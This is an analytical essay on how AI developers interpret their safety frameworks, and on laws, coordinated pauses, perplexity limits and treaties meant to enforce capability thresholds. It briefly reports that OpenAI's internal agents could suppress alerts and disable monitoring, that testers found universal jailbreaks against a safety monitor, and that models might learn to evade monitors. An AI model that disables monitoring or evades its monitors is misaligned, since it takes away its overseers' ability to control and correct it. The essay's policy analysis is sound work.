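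The burden of proof is a bigger problem for OpenAI's case. The company rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to assume the ability was absent. If it had applied the hacking rule to both, it would have needed the extra safeguards, and it conceded that its internal monitoring was not yet good enough for the safeguards report this would have involved. The monitoring reviewed models' actions only afterward, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI's readiness to use its own model therefore depended on the meaning of one phrase.

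California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. The state did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to the danger the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent, though it does not show what the framework meant in February.

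A company with two safety frameworks can report test results under the less demanding one. By September, the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had broken AI law at least three times that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* relays the group's claim that OpenAI published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate rating for loss of control, and maintained that it had complied with the law. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

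### Asking staff whether a model can do their jobs

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic could rule this out with little effort while its models failed a simpler test, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By early 2026 its models could probably pass that test, since Transformer's comparison puts Opus 4.6 at around 11 hours. Anthropic then relied on its own judgement, informed partly by surveys of its staff.

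Researchers understand a junior colleague's daily work better than any benchmark can measure it. But they also know their answer could affect their employer, and "fully" is a demanding standard, because a model that did almost everything but failed at one routine duty would not meet it. Enthusiasm for a tool can push their answers the other way, and a survey within one company cannot correct for either bias.

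In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Few companies volunteer such an admission. Crossing the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's obligations. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written safety argument about misalignment. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

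A change of wording in April mattered more. The rewritten policy had moved the threshold to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. The distinction is reasonable, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. It also meant that staff reports of large productivity gains could not show that the threshold had been crossed. If doubled productivity had counted, the twelvefold gain that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in the autumn would have been six times what was needed.

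Anthropic was days away from listing its shares when it did determine, in November, that it had met the threshold. It would have been unlikely to reach that conclusion then if it had been interpreting the evidence purely to suit itself.

### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A company preparing to sell shares on that scale has reasons to avoid a finding that would delay its next product. OpenAI had a more immediate goal in February, when Nolan reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding.

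In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegation.

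Having an incentive does not prove that a company acted on it. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 footnote a year and a half before the share offering, so the offering can hardly explain the change, although Anthropic was already competing for customers. The offering also created incentives both to publicize and to play down news that AI had doubled the company's pace, since it might attract some investors and frighten others.

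Bias can also arise without bad faith. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and the response does not happen if any one of the four judgements is too lenient. If a slight preference for the convenient answer gives each judgement an independent 15 percent chance of being too lenient (an invented figure), the trigger has a 48 percent chance of failing, even though nobody has lied or made a large mistake.

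### When developers assumed the worst

Developers have also read uncertain results against their own interest. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, nearly four weeks before it was sure. Months before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High in hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

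GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case, because OpenAI gave it a High rating despite good evidence for a lower one. The model passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests, but OpenAI considered this necessary for a High rating, not sufficient. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved 72 percent of its problems on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than two older OpenAI models, and none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have cited these results to keep the lower rating. It also counts a model's refusals as successes when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, so that a model that refuses a task is not mistaken for one that can't do it.

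A cautious rating means less, however, if the company then accepts weak safeguards. In 1,375 hours, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks against the monitor that OpenAI had built to block dangerous hacking requests. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build one that worked on 78 percent of the test requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that its account checks would catch users who got past the monitor and that it could repair the gaps. Anthropic's first policy required safeguards to withstand dozens of hours of expert attack, a test the monitor would have failed, though Anthropic wrote that standard mainly with other dangers in mind.

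In these cases, both companies assumed the worst about a model when they had the matching safeguards ready or nearly ready. Anthropic had built its classifiers before it tested Opus 4, and OpenAI had spent months on the measures it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex's customers. The disputed readings came where the safeguards were in doubt, as with OpenAI's internal monitoring and perhaps Anthropic's protection against insiders. A handful of cases can suggest this pattern but cannot establish it. If it holds, spending early on safeguards would also make test results more trustworthy, because executives would have less to lose by accepting them.

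### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives for changing a rule or interpretation, but they can ask when the company made the change, whether it loosened or tightened the requirement, whether the company published its reasons, and whether anyone independent checked the change first.

| Reading | Timing | Direction | Published reasons | Outside review |
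|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Eight days before activation | Looser | For the change, but not for its date | None published beforehand |
| OpenAI ties GPT-5.3-Codex's internal safeguards to autonomy | In the release document | Looser than the reading critics took from the text | Yes, with a promise to clarify the framework | None published on the wording |
| Anthropic defines its research threshold by capability, not productivity | Seven months before it met the threshold | Narrower | Yes, after readers raised the ambiguity | METR's, seven months later |
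| OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking | At release | Stricter | Yes | Irregular and two government institutes tested the model |

Loosening a rule just before a release deserves suspicion, even if the reasons are good. A company that tightens a rule at that point is delaying itself, and one that loosens a rule a year ahead gives everyone time to object. A developer could avoid the suspicion by letting any looser requirement take effect only with its next model. A short period for public comment would also help somewhat. Either rule would sometimes hold a company to a requirement it had good reason to drop, but that is a modest drawback if changes of this kind are as minor as Anthropic said its own was.

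Published reasons help only if people can find them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, it recorded the decision in the policy's change log, but its main page listing revisions did not mention that it had dropped a promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson, when asked about the change, called the 2023 policy "outdated".

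Outside reviews vary widely in what they cover. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could have noticed a missing report but would have had no mandate to challenge the conclusion of a complete one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy, because they could watch the company make all four judgements. An outside tester receives a finished model and a deadline, but an embedded evaluator with access close to an employee's could see which tests the company ran and did not publish, how the results looked under another scoring rule, and who proposed changes to the wording and when. METR gave a further reason in June, arguing that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot check that a model has not simply learned to evade its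 monitors, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators less access than they promised because protecting trade secrets makes the full promise expensive and awkward to keep. The difficulty is real, but a company could also use it as a respectable reason to withhold almost anything.

Evaluators need the right to publish their findings as well as access. METR did its June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request and understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic redacted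 much of METR's November report on the company's pace of development, so evaluators with far better access faced a similar limit on what they could publish.

An evaluator who may not publish can still change a decision by persuading the people who make it. For the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the ASL-3 footnote, though, a dated note from someone independent would have been more useful. Written before the release, it would have said whether the company had met the rule as it then stood. An evaluator could write such a note in a page without revealing anything about how the model works, but neither company has promised to allow this.

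## Can law or agreement make the responses happen?

An evaluator inside a company can object when the company interprets its rules to suit itself, but cannot make the company act on the objection. A government might be able to force it to act. The laws that now apply to AI developers, or soon will, can compel a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, submit to an outside audit, or take a model off the market, but none was written to stop a training run.

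### Holding a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The company must then follow its published framework. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

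This gives a voluntary promise legal force, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the developer still writes the promise and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore abandon a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply with the statute. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of keeping the promise. For a hypothetical company whose pretraining chips cost $1 billion a year, leaving them idle for six weeks would cost about 115 times the maximum fine for one violation.

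New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside audit. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test or did not install a safeguard, which the developer might not have disclosed. However, an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework will find little to criticize if the developer follows a weak framework perfectly.

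### The European Union can close its market

The EU AI Act gives a regulator much more power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

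A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Of these rules, this promise is the closest to an order to stop training, but each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

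The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the Commission objected to a training run in Texas, it could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe. That threat would matter to a company planning to sell the model there, but much less to one that wanted it mainly to automate its own research.

### Could the US government stop a training run?

US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from the market in June, although Congress did not design those controls to enforce capability thresholds.

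Stopping a training run would need a bolder reading of the law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. By directing enough of those supplies to a government project, the president might in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. This would concentrate development in the government project, which could continue training.

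AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A commenter on the project's blog pointed out that no US statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The commenter thought the remaining options were the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that the second had become a weak option since the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. No president has used either act to pace a technology. A developer ordered to stop a training run would have good grounds to sue, and the run might finish before the courts ruled.

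| Rule | What it can compel | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, compliance with it, incident reports | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | As in California | As in California |
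| Illinois' SB 315 | An outside audit | Not through the audit itself | Not through the audit itself |
| EU AI Act | Tests, safeguards, restriction or recall of a model | Yes, within the EU | Not directly |
| US export controls | Limits on foreign access | Yes, in effect, as with Fable 5 | No order so far |
| White House Accord | Nothing; it is voluntary | No | No |

The last row refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press described it as a deal to "self-police".

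The agreement may still be useful as a starting point for legislation. According to OpenAI's Sam Altman, the signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. If several companies adopt the same standard, a legislature can later make it compulsory with less argument over what it should contain. Until then, a company that finds the standard too expensive can leave the agreement.

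### Pausing together

Even a developer that a law holds firmly to its own framework may stop alone while its rivals carry on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a way round this in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays scheduled runs, stops developing and deploying similar models, and restricts access to similar models already in use. It also stops publishing related research.
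3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme differs from a general moratorium because nothing stops until a model fails a test. Because a pause would be so disruptive, Alaga and Schuett wanted the bar for failure to be very high, but they did not specify exactly where it should be. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom at least somewhat agreed that leading laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

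Astra shows how the scheme might work and where it would be hard to apply. If the scheme had been in force in August 2026, and OpenAI's inability to rule out Critical cyber ability had counted as a failure, OpenAI would have stopped training Astra and notified its rivals. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether Fable 5, which was already on sale, was "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power, but leave the choice of measure to later research. Companies keep most of those details secret, and two models that are similar on all four might still differ greatly in hacking ability.

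The scheme also affects which test results companies want. A leading developer would have even more reason to avoid failing, because a failure could stop its products as well as its training. A developer that was behind might welcome a failure, since a pause by everyone would stop the leaders too. An independent tester would reduce both temptations.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under set conditions. In the third, one auditor tests models from several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

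### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes the middle two versions risky. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly hold back products limit supply, as a cartel does, leaving customers with higher prices or older models.

A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A pause agreement differs in important ways, because it would be temporary, follow a specific test and leave prices alone. The law also often permits companies to set safety standards together. But a general counsel would want more assurance before letting a company sign.

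If each company decides for itself to pause after reading a rival's public warning, there may be no agreement for a court to strike down. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026 without an agreement. Pausing independently is legally safer, but nobody can count on it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could pass on the warnings, which would avoid some of the antitrust concerns. Only the fourth version, in which a statute requires the pause, removes most of the problem, because a company that stops is then obeying the law, whatever its competitors do.

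### A shared threshold measured by perplexity

To pause together, companies need a trigger that means the same thing at each company. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The test looks at the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the log-perplexity is

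−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. For example, if a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the product is 10 percent. The log-perplexity is then ln(10)/3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

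According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of their training data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what appeared as the models' scores fell.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
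|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens, a model that scores 0.76 assigns the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model scoring 0.99 does.

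Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety work will keep up.

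A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea as company policy. Their post argues for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They would use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds at which developers have to prove their safeguards. They put monitorability first because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. They wrote that OpenAI had paused in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

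Perplexity has an advantage over the tests in the existing frameworks because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining, long before the model can hold a conversation or attempt a hacking task. Most tests for dangerous capabilities come later, when the developer already has the weights. A limit on perplexity could stop a run before it finished, which is what Anthropic wanted from its triggers in 2023. It would also account for improvements in method. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

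### What perplexity misses

The best argument against relying on OpenAI's published figures is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, almost entirely through training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason before they answer. An industry agreement in 2023 to stop at a score slightly better than GPT-4's would have blocked few of those gains. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may work better now, but a company that reached a limit could still put its effort into the training that follows pretraining.

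Pachocki acknowledged this gap, and Mint's *Explained* lists his three other reservations. Perplexity does not directly measure any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so progress will seem to slow near it even as each small gain brings a larger jump in ability. Companies also test on different data.

The last, practical problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Two equally good models might each have an average log-perplexity of 0.2 per byte of text. If one company's tokens average four bytes and the other's five, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. Converting the scores to bits per byte would correct for this, since both models would then score 0.29.

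Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, roughly level with the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the private test set. Other companies would need a common test, and under a limit they would gain by looking less capable than they are. Outsiders watch for inflated results on ordinary leaderboards, where companies gain from a high rank, but whoever ran this test would need to know that each company had submitted its best model.

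PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. That matters less for a safety limit than for a product comparison, since a model can be dangerous without being reliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

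Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post by Altman and Brockman does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Judging by Pachocki's figures, a useful limit would probably come before 0.7, where he expects new abilities that nobody may be testing for. But a common limit sets the leader back most. Followers would catch up while the leader waited, and everyone would start again almost level when the limit rose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams take the most risk when the contest is close, so the safeguards required at the limit would have to be good.

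Anthropic has not yet published comparable scores. Mowshowitz called on it to do so, and complained that the company prefers tests of capability but has not named a concrete alternative. He also offered an excuse for the company, which was in a "quiet period" after its share offering until 14 December. During that period, US securities law restricts what it can publish, and any figure missing from its prospectus could become grounds for a lawsuit.

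### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses the part that OpenAI left out by putting government in charge of enforcement. Amodei calls it an early outline for legislation. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of the essay's five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

- Developers would have to assess risks before they release a model, and also when they start training one or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
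- Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a set procedure to block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor. A regulator could extend the wait.
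- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model above a certain capability level if it lacked safeguards to match.

The last principle is an if-then commitment enforced by a regulator. The developer could no longer decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and its American rivals would face the same rule. The second principle would require officials to find that a particular model was too dangerous, while the fifth would require them to find only that the required protections were missing. Missing protections are easier to prove, and a company could prepare for the requirement in advance.

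However, a legislature cannot create a safeguard by requiring one, so the fifth principle would turn any gap in the science into a delay. Its drafters would have to decide how capable is too capable, and how to tell while a model was still in training. Amodei's scheme has an enforcer but no way to measure capability. OpenAI's scheme, which has no enforcer, could supply that measure, although neither company has proposed combining the two.

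Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. The leading companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them, so requiring these tests would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result. A law's effect would therefore depend largely on whether the power to block models survived lobbying.

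Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed "in most areas", and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by negligence even if they comply with it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) places this in a dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Replacing state laws with a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer obligations than SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose now.

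Some politicians think the principles are too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would settle whether a company may continue, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

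The 60 to 90 day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic is already trying a shorter, 14-day wait. During that time, staff may still use a new model for security and safety work once the company has found it safe for internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said the wait could get longer over time.

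A wait keeps a company's researchers a little behind its best model at all times. The effect is easy to estimate if the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. A wait also limits how many times a year one model could help build the next, even if training took no time.

| Waiting period | Task length of the model in use, compared with the newest | Most generations possible in a year |
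|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92 percent | 26 |
| 60 days | 71 percent | 6 |
| 90 days | 60 percent | 4 |

Anthropic's trial therefore burdens it little in ordinary conditions, and 26 generations a year would hardly count as a limit. The longer waits would matter even now. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic could not have used a model it completed in early October for capability research until January. The longer waits would matter far more if AI could build a successor in days, because people would have at least two months to study each model before it helped develop the next.

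Whether the rule works depends on its details. Amodei would apply it to models with substantially greater abilities, so a developer might release a series of small improvements and claim that the rule covered none of them. Safety research and capability research also overlap, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions usually makes it more useful. An inspector would have to read internal usage logs to see which kind of research a model was doing, and a company that wanted to cheat would label its capability research as safety research.

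### A treaty to stop

Domestic law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter proposal, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could continue without catastrophic risk, but people would keep today's AI applications.

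The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the amount that brings a company under California's law. Runs above 10^22 would need monitoring. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and supervise any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s, each rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second, would take about two years to complete a forbidden run. Finishing much sooner would take many more chips, which are easier to find.

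Amodei's waiting period would delay each model, while the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would stop successive models from being built. They partly accept his objection that a general pause is infeasible, since they concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

A limit on computing power is easier to check than one on perplexity, which is just a number on a computer. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity, and a few companies make most of the advanced chips. But a computing limit weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today, almost enough to fall under SB 53. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

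Nobody knows how to verify such a ban well. The training methods that RAND found hard to protect would be just as hard to inspect, especially if researchers developed them in small experiments. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Even checking chips would be difficult, because inspectors would need to find out what the chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. A state that suspected another of cheating could demand more intrusive inspections or break the ban itself.

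### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. They described the subject of the talks differently. According to Axios, the American side called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The September announcements included no limit on training and no inspection system.

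An incident channel could still help. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might keep officials from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. The channel would also be a modest first test of whether each side will disclose embarrassing information to the other, which any treaty with inspections would constantly require.

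Amodei welcomed the talks, but he also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips and supports three bills as ways to restrain China. The controls may be the main reason for the American lead, which lets the United States pause briefly without falling behind. They also give Beijing a reason to see American calls for restraint as an attempt to stay ahead. Karnofsky had a similar worry about a company that proposes a pause after falling behind, and a government that was behind might be just as suspicious of a leader's offer if the leader kept restricting its access to chips.

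*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about restraint between countries, though fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that efforts on the necessary scale have precedents. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but a later post from the group suggests that starting at home may be better. A country that already inspects its own developers could bring working inspectors and tested definitions to a negotiation, and could stop its own companies if the talks succeeded.
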